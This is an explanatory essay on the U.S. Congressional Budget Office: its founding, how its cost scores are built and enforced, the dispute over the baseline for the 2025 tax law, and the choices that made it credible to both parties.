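# The Congressional Budget Office and the credibility of neutral scorekeepers

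## What a budget scorekeeper does and why its numbers carry weight

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is a nonpartisan agency of the United States Congress that estimates how much proposed laws would change federal spending, revenue and the deficit, usually over the next ten years. People in Washington call the estimate for a bill its score. Legislators and journalists mostly treat the score as the official cost of the bill. An office whose estimates have this status is called a budget scorekeeper.

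Legislatures need scorekeepers because their members cannot estimate the budget effects of bills themselves. A health bill may change who buys insurance, what hospitals charge and how much tax employers owe, and a member who has to vote on it within days has no means of adding up the result. The bill's sponsors want it to look cheap, its opponents want it to look expensive, the affected industries have money at stake, and the president has a program to defend. Any of their figures might be right, but a member who does not share their aims has little reason to rely on them. When each side brings its own number, the debate tends to stall over which one to believe.

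### Who produces the numbers

The Congressional Budget Office (2026) says it has about 270 staff, mostly economists and policy analysts, and typically publishes about a thousand cost estimates a year. The law requires CBO to score nearly every bill that a full committee of the House or Senate approves. The staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), which has members from both chambers, estimate how much changes to income, payroll, estate and excise taxes would raise or lose, and CBO must by law use their figures. For the climate and health law that Congress passed in 2022, JCT estimated the cost of the clean-energy tax credits and CBO the cost of the clean-energy grants. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prepares the president's budget and makes estimates on the president's behalf. In other countries, independent public bodies called fiscal councils forecast, cost or review the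 government's budget. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, for instance, judges whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal objectives.

CBO reserves the word "scorekeepers" for the House and Senate Budget Committees, which decide whether a bill breaks the budget rules. People commonly use the word for the estimators too, since the committees draw on their figures.

### Why Congress wanted its own numbers

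Congress created CBO in the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974, at the end of a fight with President Richard Nixon over who controlled federal spending. Nixon would sign appropriations bills and then refuse to spend the money on programs he opposed, a practice called impoundment. The intended recipients sued, and Nixon lost all but one of the cases at the appellate level, according to the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group. He had a stronger argument outside the courts. Congress decided spending one bill at a time and had no procedure for adding up the bills or comparing the total with revenue, so he argued that nobody could restrain the total if presidents could not hold money back.

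The criticism was fair. In *The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 (P.L. 93-344)*, a legislative history for the Congressional Research Service, Schick (1975) counted at least thirteen regular appropriations bills a year, plus supplemental bills and dozens of other measures that committed money. Members never voted on the total.

Schick also describes a forecast that shows why members wanted an estimating office as well as a new procedure. In January 1972 Nixon proposed a budget of $246.3 billion. On July 26, early in the fiscal year, he demanded that Congress cap spending at $250 billion, warning that spending might otherwise exceed his budget by as much as $7 billion. The White House later projected spending as high as $261 billion. Congress argued over the cap until October, then passed it in a bill that also canceled it. Exactly a year after Nixon's demand, OMB announced that the government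 had spent $246.6 billion, almost exactly what he had first proposed.

The administration claimed that its restraint had brought spending down. Economists at the Brookings Institution, including Alice Rivlin, later CBO's first director, published a critical analysis of that claim. Even if the administration was partly right, the only forecast Congress had in the summer of 1972 came from a president who was asking for the power to make cuts as he saw fit. Schick traces the creation of CBO to this dependence on executive agencies for budget information. The 1974 act allowed CBO's director to obtain data directly from those agencies. It also created the two Budget Committees and a yearly budget resolution, in which Congress would set totals for spending, revenue and debt. Nixon signed the act on July 12, 1974, less than a month before he resigned.

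The budget scholar Philip Joyce (2024), in *The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act at 50*, sees nothing improper in OMB's position. Its mission is to support the president's policies, and presidents have an incentive to play up the good effects of those policies and play down the bad ones. The problem was that before 1974, a skeptical reporter or senator had no other source for a figure. Joyce, who worked at CBO in the early 1990s and broadly admires it, adds that CBO's estimates also changed OMB's. Former OMB career staff told him that they used the prospect of a CBO estimate to talk political appointees out of their more optimistic claims.

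### How a score acquires force

CBO cannot stop a bill. Its scores matter because some of Congress's own rules depend on budget estimates, and because politicians and reporters use the same estimates for their own purposes.

Once Congress adopts a budget resolution, each committee has an allocation, a limit on the spending in the bills it sends forward. Suppose a committee may add $10 billion over the period, and its bill scores at $12 billion. Any member can then raise a point of order, an objection that the bill violates the rules. If the presiding officer sustains it, the chamber cannot take up the bill, as the Tax Policy Center's *How is a budget resolution enforced?* explains. The committee has to find $2 billion in savings or the votes to set the rule aside.

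Scores matter most in reconciliation, a procedure in which Congress uses the budget resolution to instruct committees to change spending or revenue by set amounts. The Senate may debate a reconciliation bill for only 20 hours, so the minority cannot filibuster it by refusing to end debate, and a simple majority can pass it. Most of the large partisan laws of recent decades passed this way. The bill must meet its targets and satisfy the Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, which excludes "extraneous" provisions, including those that would raise deficits after the years the bill covers and those whose budget effects are merely incidental to their purpose.

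Both tests have changed what Congress enacts. Lawmakers have written expiry dates into tax cuts, including those of 2017, so that the bills would not show a cost in later years. In 2021 Democrats had to leave a minimum wage increase out of their pandemic relief bill because its budget effects counted as incidental, although CBO had estimated that it would add tens of billions of dollars to deficits. The score did not settle the matter because the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, had to judge what the provision was for.

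Pay-as-you-go rules also depend on scores. In the Budget Enforcement Act of 1990, Congress required itself to offset tax cuts and increases in mandatory spending (programs such as Social Security that continue without a yearly appropriation) with savings or tax increases elsewhere. Versions of the rule have lapsed and returned since, and the House and Senate do not always use the same one. A Senate Budget Committee guide to the 2016 budget resolution describes a pay-as-you-go point of order that applied only in the Senate and a "cut-as-you-go" rule that applied only in the House. A bill with the same score could therefore face a procedural objection in one chamber but not the other.

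Scorekeeping requires a single figure, and CBO's analysts generally aim for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. Critics have asked why they do not publish the range. Joyce (2021), in *The Role of the Congressional Budget Office in a Modern Congress*, his testimony to a House committee, answered that nobody could enforce a budget limit against a cost "somewhere between X and Y", and that a bill's supporters would quote the low end as its cost while opponents quoted the high end. A single figure avoids these problems but looks more precise than it is. Joyce told the committee that there is almost no chance of the point estimate being correct.

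Much of a score's effect comes before any vote. Committee staff send CBO drafts, get preliminary figures back, often in confidence, and rewrite the text if it would cost more than they intended. The best-known case is the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. President Obama had promised not to sign a health bill that added to the deficit, a promise that one former Senate staffer told Joyce had "handed CBO the keys". His allies therefore drafted and redrafted the bill's provisions with CBO's methods in mind.

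Scores also have influence through news coverage, which requires no procedural rule. President Clinton's administration claimed that his national health plan would reduce the deficit over ten years. CBO estimated that the plan would increase it, and Joyce counts this disagreement among the reasons the plan failed. In 2017, CBO estimated that a House bill to repeal much of the Affordable Care Act would leave 23 million more people uninsured after ten years. This estimate of coverage, rather than cost, became a central argument against the bill.

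### Advisory, and sometimes ignored

A score is legally only advice. The Congressional Budget Office describes its estimates as figures that Congress can, but need not, use to enforce budget rules, and leaves enforcement to the Budget Committees. A point of order has no effect unless a member raises it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Points of Order in the Congressional Budget Process* notes. In the House, a simple majority can adopt a special rule that sets points of order aside before debate starts. The Senate can also waive its budget rules, but waiving most of them takes sixty votes, so the rules constrain the Senate more than the House.

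Congress also does not always wait for CBO's estimate. In 2021 testimony, Joyce cited CBO's count of 291 formal estimates for bills that reached the floor of either chamber. CBO had finished three quarters of them before members took up the bill. The rest came too late to inform the debate, in some cases because leaders were unwilling to wait.

An unwelcome score also does not stop a majority that is determined to pass a bill. From 1980 until the mid-1990s, Congress used reconciliation mainly to reduce deficits. Since then, most reconciliation bills have increased deficits, including the 2017 tax cuts and the 2021 pandemic relief law. Joyce concludes that CBO's influence over the budget as a whole rises and falls with politicians' interest in deficits, and that it has been limited for the past fifteen years or so. Its influence over the details of individual bills has been much steadier.

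### Accuracy, slant and credibility

A scorekeeper's accuracy, neutrality and credibility are different things, though people who praise or attack one tend to treat them as the same. Accuracy is how close its estimates come to outcomes, whichever way the errors fall. Neutrality means that the errors don't consistently favor one party, policy or interest. Credibility is the degree to which people who dislike an estimate still act on it. Obama's allies, for example, rewrote their own bill to get a better score.

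An office can be inaccurate without any slant. The Congressional Budget Office reports that its June 2024 projections for fiscal year 2025 underestimated revenues by 6 percent and outlays by 2 percent, and so overestimated the deficit by 0.7 percent of GDP. An error in one year is almost no evidence of slant, which would show up only as a pattern over many years or many bills.

An office can also be widely believed and still be badly wrong. In 2001 CBO projected budget surpluses of about $5.6 trillion over ten years. The White House projected much the same, and Congress passed President George W. Bush's tax cut on the understanding that there was a surplus to spend. The government was back in deficit the next year. Joyce notes that neither office had recognized that the dot-com boom was temporary. Part of the gap also came from laws that Congress passed later, including the tax cut, which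 CBO left out because its projections assume existing law. Even so, the forecast was far off. The president's own estimators made the same mistake, so it is hard to see partisan slant in it.

Joyce describes OMB's career staff as high-quality, and their estimate for a given bill may well be closer to the truth than CBO's. But members of the opposing party discount it because OMB works for the president.

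An accusation of bias is weak evidence of bias. After CBO estimated that 23 million more people would be uninsured, OMB's director, Mick Mulvaney, suggested that the office had "some sort of bias in favor of a government mandate". EconoFact's *Has the day of the Congressional Budget Office come and gone?* (2017) replied that Republican leaders in Congress had appointed CBO's director only two years earlier. Neither point proves much, because Mulvaney was reasoning from a single estimate he disliked, and an office can lean in ways its director neither intends nor notices. Settling the question would require comparing many estimates with what later happened.

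Because a majority can often waive the rules or vote without waiting for a score, CBO's influence depends heavily on its credibility. The first question is how an office earns credibility with people who will regularly dislike its numbers, and how it keeps it through changes of government and errors as large as the one in 2001. The second is whether an AI system, or an institute that relied on one for its estimates, could be as credible. Accurate estimates alone would not be enough, just as they are not enough for OMB.

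## How a cost estimate is made, and where judgment enters

A hypothetical bill would pay $1,000 a year to people who care for a disabled relative. An analyst at CBO finds that 10 million people would qualify and expects 70 percent of them to claim the money, a rate economists call take-up. She expects half that rate in the first year, while people are still hearing about the program. The program would cost $3.5 billion in the first year and $7 billion in each of the next nine, so the score would be $66.5 billion over the ten-year budget window.

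Choosing the inputs is harder than multiplying them. The score would have been $57 billion at 60 percent take-up and $76 billion at 80 percent. The analyst has to choose a take-up rate before anyone has claimed any money, and she makes similar choices at almost every stage of the estimate.

### The request and the text

The process usually starts when a committee votes to approve a bill, though committees and party leaders can ask for an estimate at other points. CBO reported in its *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026), written replies to members of the House Budget Committee, that it receives significantly more requests each year than its resources can support. It therefore has to decide which requests wait. The 1974 act puts the Budget Committees first and also gives priority to the appropriations and tax-writing committees. If CBO ranks requests badly, lawmakers may vote on a bill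 before its estimate is ready.

The analyst then reads the bill. CBO says on its website that it takes legislation as written and does not predict how Congress might later amend it. It sees no plausible alternative, since a score that included predictions about future Congresses would be hard to interpret. But bills often leave decisions to the executive branch, and the analyst must predict those. For example, a 2019 bill directed the Department of Education to study the physical condition of every public school in the country. CBO expected the department to combine existing data with a survey and inspections of a sample of schools, which would cost less than extensive site visits.

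That example comes from *CBO Explains Common Sources of Uncertainty in Cost Estimates for Legislation* (CBO 2025), which also describes a bill that CBO and the affected agency interpreted differently. That bill, also from 2019, concerned the Indian Health Service's duty to treat Native Americans held in jails run by tribes or the Bureau of Indian Affairs. The health service thought the bill could require it to provide significantly more care. After consulting committee staff and the bureau, CBO concluded that the bill only clarified which clinic had to treat an inmate from elsewhere, so it estimated no significant cost. The estimate would have been higher under the health service's interpretation.

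In the invented bill, the word "disabled" might cause the same kind of error. If the department running the program defined it broadly enough to raise the number of eligible people from 10 million to 12 million, the score at 70 percent take-up would be $79.8 billion. Such an error becomes apparent when the department publishes its rules, often long after the vote.

### The baseline

A score is the difference between two projections, one with the bill and one without it. The projection without the bill is the baseline. Suppose the bill would also repeal an older program that pays 2 million of the same people $500 a year. That program costs $1 billion a year, so repealing it lowers the bill's ten-year score by $10 billion, to $56.5 billion. Now suppose the older program is due to expire after one more year. If the baseline assumes it will end on schedule, repealing it saves only $1 billion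 and the score is $65.5 billion. If the baseline assumes Congress will renew it, the score stays at $56.5 billion.

CBO cannot choose between those assumptions. Its baseline generally follows current law, but the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985 requires several departures. For most spending programs with outlays above $50 million in the current year, CBO must assume that the program continues after it expires. It must also assume that Social Security and highway programs pay in full after their trust funds run out, even though the law would not allow it, and that expiring excise taxes dedicated to trust funds stay in place.

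CBO estimated that these departures added $3.1 trillion to the deficits in its January 2025 baseline for 2026–2035, before interest. Continuing the expiring programs added $1.8 trillion of spending, of which $1.1 trillion was for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor households buy food. Paying trust-fund benefits in full added $1.7 trillion, and the excise taxes reduced deficits by $0.4 trillion. CBO's "current-law" baseline therefore mixes current law with departures from it, which became important in 2025.

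For programs that Congress funds one year at a time, CBO projects the latest amount forward with inflation. In 2022, applying this rule to a large infrastructure law that Congress had just passed would put much more spending in the baseline than the law had provided. CBO consulted the Budget Committees about what to do, then applied the rule and disclosed that its treatment of the law had added $839 billion to projected outlays for 2022–2032.

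Other baseline choices are CBO's own. When an administration formally proposes a regulation, CBO typically includes half of its expected budgetary effect, because the regulation may not become final. The estimated savings from a bill to block it would then generally be about half of what the regulation would have cost. If the regulation becomes final, CBO includes the full effect, and the estimated savings from blocking it double without any change in the bill.

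A bill's estimated savings can also depend on forecasts in the baseline. SNAP benefits are based on the cost of a basket of foods that the Department of Agriculture must reevaluate every five years. CBO expected the 2027 and 2032 reevaluations to raise that cost. A 2024 bill would have limited increases to the inflation rate, so part of its estimated savings came from preventing increases that had not yet happened. If the department did not raise the basket's cost, the limit would save less than CBO estimated.

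Errors in the baseline are hard to separate from errors in the score. CBO says that when spending on a program exceeds expectations after Congress has changed it, it is generally unclear whether the baseline projection or the estimate of the new law was wrong.

### Data and behavior

CBO draws on government surveys, tax statistics, agency records and outside experts to estimate how many people a bill would affect. Sometimes nobody has collected the data it needs. One bill would have charged a royalty on gold, copper and other hardrock minerals from federal land, but the government keeps no comprehensive record of how much miners take from that land. CBO built its estimate from a report on gold production in Nevada, national production data and maps of mines. For a bill that would have repaid communities for cleaning up hazardous spills, CBO projected about 80 incidents a year at an average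 of $230,000 each, or roughly $18 million a year, though a single severe accident could cost several times the average.

The analyst would reach the estimate of 10 million eligible carers in a similar way, by counting survey respondents who meet the bill's conditions, knowing that people misreport their income and health. A 10 percent error in that count would change the score by 10 percent, or $6.65 billion.

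The analyst has the most freedom in estimating take-up, which depends on what people do. Each percentage point changes the estimate by $950 million over the window. She can look to an existing program that resembles the new one, but her choice of program largely determines the result. For example, people who must file a long application claim at lower rates than people who receive money automatically. In one case, CBO had limited information about how many service members would pay into an education benefit if they had more time to decide, and it settled on 75 percent.

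CBO sometimes estimates an overall outcome without predicting the individual decisions behind it. In 2012 the Supreme Court in effect let each state choose whether to expand Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. CBO estimated what share of the affected people lived in states likely to expand fully, partly or not at all, weighed the probabilities, and aimed for the middle of the range of possible outcomes.

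Similarly, an analyst scoring the invented bill who thought 60, 70 and 80 percent equally likely would report the cost at 70 percent, and members would see $66.5 billion. CBO describes the main sources of uncertainty when an estimate is especially doubtful, but it generally does not give a range. When asked why, CBO said that calculating one would substantially delay the estimate, and that there is less data on the likelihood of different outcomes than on averages. It does publish ranges for some larger projections, such as the deficit, where it can use its past errors to calculate a range with a two-thirds chance of containing the result.

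The number of claims eventually reveals a mistaken estimate of take-up. If an analyst expected 35 percent of eligible people to claim a benefit in the first year and only 30 percent did, the program might be unpopular or just slow to start. Analysts would need claims from the second and third years to tell which.

### Taxes and the Joint Committee

If the bill delivered its $1,000 as an income tax credit, the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, whose revenue figures CBO must use, would make most of the estimate. They also predict behavior, such as how many investors will sell their assets earlier or later when Congress changes the tax rate on capital gains.

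The two staffs have to coordinate their work on a large bill because its provisions interact. Suppose the payment stayed a spending program but counted as taxable income, and recipients owed an average of 10 percent on it. The Treasury would recover $6.65 billion over the window. CBO would estimate the payments and the Joint Committee's staff the tax on them, so both would need to use the same take-up rate. A mistake in dividing the work would leave money out of the total or count it twice. Scoring each provision separately and adding the results can also give a different total from scoring the whole bill.

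### Review, release and revision

The analyst's draft cost estimate goes through several levels of review, first by colleagues and then by managers. Slides by CBO (2021) show that other analysts, unit chiefs, deputy division directors and division directors review baseline projections, and that the director and senior staff examine the major components. Outside specialists review CBO's longer reports, and panels of economic and health advisers comment on its methods, but a typical cost estimate gets only internal review.

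Reviewers judge whether a figure is defensible partly by comparing it with earlier estimates. If CBO assumed 55 percent take-up for a similar benefit last year, an analyst who assumes 70 percent now has to explain why. When this check fails, two similar bills receive different scores without an explanation. The check is unlikely to catch a mistake that everyone at CBO shares, because the earlier estimate would contain it too.

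Informal estimates for members who are still drafting skip much of this review. CBO sends a formal estimate to the bill's sponsor and to the leaders of both parties on the relevant committees and the Budget Committees at the same time, so neither party can use the number before the other has seen it. It then posts the estimate online. By law the estimate must explain its basis, and many have a section on the reasoning, methods and data.

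Outsiders can usually follow that reasoning but often cannot rerun the calculation. CBO publishes code for some models, including the one it uses to project private health insurance premiums, and it promised in *Transparency at CBO* (2026) to release more code and technical documentation during the year. Many models rely on tax records or other data that the law forbids CBO to release. Even without the data, publishing a model could let a user work backward from published projections to the confidential inputs. Preparing code for outsiders also takes analysts' time away from scoring bills.

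After a bill becomes law, CBO usually incorporates new information by updating its baseline. In 2022 Congress gave the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) extra money for enforcement, which CBO estimated would bring in $7.1 billion by the end of fiscal year 2024. In February 2024 CBO lowered its projections, partly because the IRS had been slow to hire and train auditors. A Republican congressman later compared the $7.1 billion with the $1.3 billion the Biden administration had reported collecting. CBO replied that the $1.3 billion covered only certain initiatives and that the IRS had not tracked everything the money produced. The first estimate was probably too high, but the size of the error is unknown.

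### Drafting to the score

Because the scoring rules are public and stable, drafters can plan around them. If the sponsors of the carers' bill had room for only $50 billion, they could make people reapply every year. That might push take-up down to 60 percent and save $9.5 billion, though at $57 billion the bill would still be over the limit. The saving would be real, because a million fewer people would receive money.

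Other changes lower the score and leave the program much as it was:

- **A sunset.** If the payments end after five years, the score is $31.5 billion. That figure is right if they do end. But by then 7 million people would be receiving $1,000 a year, and few members would want to vote for taking it away.
- **A delayed start.** If payments begin in year four, the window contains only seven years of them, and the score is $45.5 billion. The program still costs $7 billion a year from year five onward. The Affordable Care Act's main insurance subsidies began in 2014, so the ten-year estimate that Congress had in 2010 included about six years of them.
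- **A shifted payment.** If the bill moves the tenth year's payment to the first day of year eleven, the score falls to $59.5 billion and recipients wait a little longer for the same money. Timing shifts also happen by accident. When October 1, the first day of the fiscal year, falls on a weekend, the government makes some payments in late September, in the previous fiscal year. The Congressional Budget Office adjusts its published deficit projections to remove that distortion.

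In reconciliation, the Byrd rule makes a delayed start less useful, because the payments would still be adding to deficits when the budget window closed. With a sunset, the payments would have ended by then.

CBO does not correct for any of this in the score, because it has committed to scoring the text as written. It can give members a separate estimate of what would happen if a temporary provision became permanent, but its usefulness depends on whether somebody asks for it and whether members consider it.

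### Interest and the wider economy

Interest is one of two costs that scores usually leave out by convention. If the government borrowed the $66.5 billion at 4 percent, it would pay about $13 billion in interest within the window, but the official cost would still be $66.5 billion. CBO says the Budget Committees would have to make any change to this long-standing practice in the estimates used for budget enforcement. It offers a public calculator for the interest and will estimate it when Congress asks.

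The other omission is the bill's effect on the size of the economy. A conventional score accounts for many changes in behavior, such as who claims a benefit, which crops farmers plant and when investors sell, but it generally holds fixed the total amount that people work, invest and produce. A dynamic score also estimates how the bill would change national output and interest rates, and how those changes would affect the budget.

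CBO (2026), in *Key Methods That CBO Used to Estimate the Macroeconomic Effects of the 2025 Reconciliation Act*, describes the procedure. For the first years CBO estimates how much a policy directly adds to demand and multiplies it by a "demand multiplier":

change in output = direct change in demand × demand multiplier

The direct change in demand depends on who gets the money. CBO assumes that households unable to borrow or save spend all of a change in their income in the year it occurs, while other households spend two cents of each dollar added to their lifetime income. If a one-time $7 billion payment were split equally between the two groups, the first would spend $3.5 billion and the second $70 million, raising demand by $3.57 billion. CBO's central multiplier over four quarters is 1.15, which gives about $4.1 billion of extra output in the first year. Its low and high estimates,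 0.38 and 1.90, give $1.4 billion and $6.8 billion. Over eight quarters the central multiplier is 0.50, so more than half of the first-year gain would be lost in the second year.

Federal revenue is about 17.5 percent of the economy. At that rate, the first-year gain in output would return about $0.7 billion of the $7 billion to the Treasury, or between $0.2 billion and $1.2 billion across CBO's range.

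For later years CBO uses a different model, in which output depends on how much people work, how much capital businesses have and how productive both are. It phases this model in. The estimates for 2025 and 2026 came entirely from the short-term model, whose weight then fell to 75 percent for 2027, 50 percent for 2028 and 25 percent for 2029. Federal borrowing also matters more over time, because a larger debt raises interest rates.

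Supporters of dynamic scoring argue that large bills almost always affect the economy, so estimates shouldn't assume they have no effect. Two tax cuts with the same conventional score might have quite different effects on work and investment, and members of Congress comparing them would want to know that. Leaving out economic effects can also make a bill look less expensive than it is, because the estimate misses the cost of higher interest rates.

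CBO gives several reasons for keeping the convention. It could not run economic models for every bill, and nearly all bills are too small for their effects on the economy to matter. The carers' payments, for example, would be about 0.02 percent of the economy. The models' results are also highly uncertain, and the models include only some of the ways a policy can affect the economy. The uncertainty matters particularly for enforcement, because a slightly more generous assumption about growth could bring a bill under a committee's limit.

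As a compromise, House rules require CBO and the Joint Committee's staff to include economic effects, where practicable, in estimates for major legislation. This seems sensible to the extent that members see both the dynamic figure, which includes those effects, and the conventional one. Members ought to consider how a very large bill would affect the economy, and comparing the two figures shows them how much of the estimate depends on the economic model.

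### The 2025 tax law and its two baselines

All of these conventions mattered in 2025. The individual tax cuts that Congress passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of 2025. Republicans used reconciliation to extend them, add new tax cuts, spend more on defense and immigration enforcement, and cut spending on Medicaid and SNAP. President Trump signed the bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, on July 4.

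CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Public Law 119-21* (2025), published on July 21, measured the law against the January 2025 baseline, which assumed the 2017 tax cuts would expire, and estimated that the law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over 2025–2034. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tax Law to Add $3.4 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) breaks this down as $4.5 trillion less revenue, partly offset by $1.1 trillion less spending.

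The Senate had used a different baseline to enforce its rules. That year's budget resolution, H. Con. Res. 14, allowed Lindsey Graham, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, to adjust the baseline for "current tax policy", including by extending provisions of the 2017 law. The Joint Committee's staff estimated the effect of extending 26 of those provisions (CBO 2025, notes to the estimate of the Senate version). With the extensions already in the baseline, keeping them added nothing to the bill's estimated cost, and the bill appeared to reduce deficits by several hundred billion dollars.

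CBO published both estimates. It had to follow the law in building its own baseline and the Senate's resolution in using Graham's, so the difference between the two results did not come from its analysts' judgment. It also answered questions from Senator Jeff Merkley, the Budget Committee's senior Democrat, about the Finance Committee's part of the bill. The resolution let that committee add up to $1.5 trillion to deficits, but CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* estimated that the committee's part would add nearly $3.5 trillion relative to the January baseline.

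Republicans therefore needed the change of baseline to pass the bill under reconciliation in the form they wanted. The new baseline kept the Finance Committee within its limit and let the 2017 tax cuts become permanent without breaking the Byrd rule.

Supporters of the current-policy baseline argue that Congress was preventing a tax increase. They say it seems strange to call the result a tax cut when most households would pay the same rates in 2026 as in 2025. They also note that CBO's baseline assumes SNAP and other expiring programs continue, so renewing them is largely free, while renewing an expiring income tax cut counts as a cost.

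The inconsistency described in the second argument is real. But the 1985 act's rule on expiring programs applies to every bill, and Congress wrote it long before knowing which programs would benefit. In 2025, by contrast, a committee chairman made an adjustment for one category of tax policy in a bill his own party was trying to pass.

Opponents object mainly that the cost of the later years never appears in any score. In the hypothetical bill, a first Congress enacts five years of payments at $31.5 billion. A second Congress makes them permanent and measures the renewal against current policy, so it scores as zero. The government then pays $7 billion a year indefinitely, a cost neither score included. The same happened with the 2017 tax cuts. Their expiry dates lowered the original score, and the current-policy baseline then removed the cost of making them permanent. Using either baseline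 consistently would have counted that cost once. Under current law it would have counted in 2025, and under current policy the 2017 law would have been scored as if it were permanent.

Republicans also argued that the law would stimulate the economy enough to offset much of its cost, and the White House rejected CBO's figures. House Budget Committee Democrats replied in *CBO Confirms the Republicans' Big Ugly Law Explodes the Deficit* that the law would not pay for itself and that its economic effects would make the fiscal picture worse.

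The version that the House passed in May would have added $2.4 trillion to deficits before interest. In its dynamic analysis, CBO estimated that economic effects, mainly higher output, would reduce that figure by $85 billion. CBO's February 2026 estimate for the enacted law included the effect of higher interest rates on federal borrowing costs. *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, a commentary from the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, reports that growth lowers deficits by $280 billion over 2025–2034 and that higher rates add $405 billion. On CBO's estimate, the law does raise growth, as Republicans had argued, but its economic effects together add $125 billion to its cost.

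| What the estimate includes | Years | Change in deficits |
|---|---|---|
| Current-policy baseline, Senate version | 2025–2034 | Several hundred billion dollars lower |
| Current-law baseline | 2025–2034 | $3.4 trillion higher |
| Current-law baseline, plus interest on the added debt | 2025–2034 | $4.1 trillion higher |
| Current-law baseline, plus interest and economic effects | 2025–2034 | $4.2 trillion higher |
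| Current-law baseline, plus interest and economic effects | 2026–2035 | $4.7 trillion higher |

The Congressional Budget Office published the $4.7 trillion figure in its February 2026 outlook. Its director, Phillip Swagel, broke it down in a note quoted by the Washington Examiner's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act will add $4.7 trillion to deficits*: $3.7 trillion before interest, $0.9 trillion of debt service, and the remainder from changes in the economy. The figure is higher than the $3.4 trillion in CBO's July score mostly because it includes interest, which the July score left out. Another half trillion came from moving the budget window, which dropped 2025, when the law had barely taken effect, and added 2035. Some headlines made it look as though CBO had raised its estimate.

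The law also makes several of its tax breaks temporary, including the one for tips, and the scores above assume that they end on schedule. According to the American Action Forum, a conservative research group, CBO estimates that making ten temporary provisions permanent would add $858 billion to deficits through 2034, bringing the total to about $5 trillion with interest. If a future Budget Committee chairman counts those provisions as current policy, renewing them will also score at zero.

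## Founding an office that both parties will believe

The 1974 act described CBO's duties in general terms and gave little detail about how the office should work. The House and Senate took seven months to agree on a director, partly because they disagreed about whether CBO should analyze policy, as the Senate wanted, or only do budget arithmetic. The Senate's candidate was Alice Rivlin. In her anniversary speech, Brookings' *40th Anniversary of the Congressional Budget Office*, she recalled that the deadlock ended only after a scandal involving an exotic dancer finished the career of Wilbur Mills, a powerful House chairman. She took office on February 24, 1975. By then the Budget Committees had hired their own analysts, some of whom wondered whether they could do CBO's job themselves.

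Rivlin's skeptics had a reasonable case, because almost everyone who works for Congress works for one party, and she was proposing an office of about 200 people who would work for neither.

### The founding choices

Rivlin (2018), in *Testimony on oversight of the Congressional Budget Office*, told the House Budget Committee that her most important contribution to CBO's credibility was insisting that it make no policy recommendations. CBO would estimate the costs and consequences of several options and leave the choice to Congress. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, did make recommendations, and California's Legislative Analyst, who does similar work for that state's legislature, routinely took positions. If CBO had endorsed a tax credit in March and scored it in May, the credit's opponents would have had good reason to distrust the score, although members who want advice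 would find an office that makes recommendations more useful.

Lawmakers also wanted this rule. In a profile of its own history and culture, the Congressional Budget Office (1990) reports that its first appropriation came with emphatic instructions to take no position on any policy issue. The lawmakers who negotiated the appropriation wrote in December 1975 that "debate over public policy must be conducted by elected officials". Congress would probably have imposed the rule on any director, but Rivlin and her successors had to keep to it for decades while members pressed them for opinions.

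CBO has made exceptions to its rule against recommending policy, on matters it regarded as technical. It recommended that Congress budget several years ahead, count federal loans by their subsidy cost and adopt a particular definition of the baseline. Congress wrote part of that definition into the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985. The choice of baseline changed the estimated cost of the 2025 tax law by trillions of dollars.

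New bosses in Congress usually bring in new staff. Rudolph Penner, who became director in 1983 after working in President Ford's budget office and at the American Enterprise Institute, was advised to do the same. Government Executive's *How the Congressional Budget Office Won Over Lawmakers* reports that Penner later said he kept the existing staff because firing them would have destroyed CBO's nonpartisan image. The law requires the director to hire on fitness alone, without regard to party, but it does not give the staff tenure. A director can therefore easily dismiss a weak analyst, and a partisan director could just as easily dismiss a good one. In 1989, half of the professional staff had been at CBO for more than five years, long enough to have worked under at least two directors.

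Rivlin also decided that CBO would address the public. Congressional staff normally work in confidence for a chairman. The 1974 act gave the public access to CBO's estimates, but Rivlin went further and sent reports to journalists, held briefings and gave interviews. The press coverage gave CBO an identity separate from the committees it served. CBO tried to deliver its reports, like its formal estimates, to all interested parties at once. However, it often briefed committee staff on a study before publishing it, because chairmen dislike learning bad news from reporters.

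CBO published its assumptions and methods along with its estimates, although this took longer and gave critics more to attack. It also disclosed its errors when it found them. In 1988 Congress added prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the health program for older people. A year later, a new survey showed that drug spending had risen faster than CBO had projected, and CBO announced that the coverage would cost much more than it had estimated. The new estimate became a factor in the debate over repealing the coverage.

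In 2018 Rivlin defended openness but told the committee that some critics seemed to think documented models were ready for any bill, when Congress often considers policies that nobody has tried. "More transparency requires more staff," she said.

Showing uncertainty proved harder than showing methods. June O'Neill, director from 1995 to 1999, recalled that CBO had to estimate the cost of the "Star Wars" missile defense system without a specific bill, so it gave low, middle and high options. Opponents seized on the high number, and Bob Dole, the Senate majority leader, complained that CBO had killed the program. Joyce seems to have been right about what politicians would do with a range.

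Leonard Burman, who was an analyst at CBO for nine years, writes in *Happy Birthday, CBO! You're A Great Role Model!* that reviewers check draft studies for any hint of bias and that the finished documents never contain a conclusions section. He found the process laborious and sometimes exasperating.

The last choice was whom to serve. CBO would have had 535 clients and no way to rank them if it had answered every member, but other committees would have had little reason to defend it if it had worked only for the Budget Committees, which the law puts first. Rivlin followed the law's order of priority but established the principle that CBO worked for all of Congress. In the 1980s other committees requested most of its studies and heard most of its testimony. An individual member who wants an analysis has to persuade a committee's chairman or its ranking member, the senior member from the minority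 party, to request it. The minority can therefore commission work, which might matter as much to CBO's acceptance as anything in its reports.

### Weak protection on paper

The law gives CBO little protection against a hostile majority. Under the U.S. Code's *Establishment* section for CBO, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate appoint the director after considering the Budget Committees' recommendations. They must ignore party and consider only fitness, but the law provides no way to enforce this. Both officers normally belong to their chamber's majority, so a party that controls both chambers can choose a director without the other party's consent.

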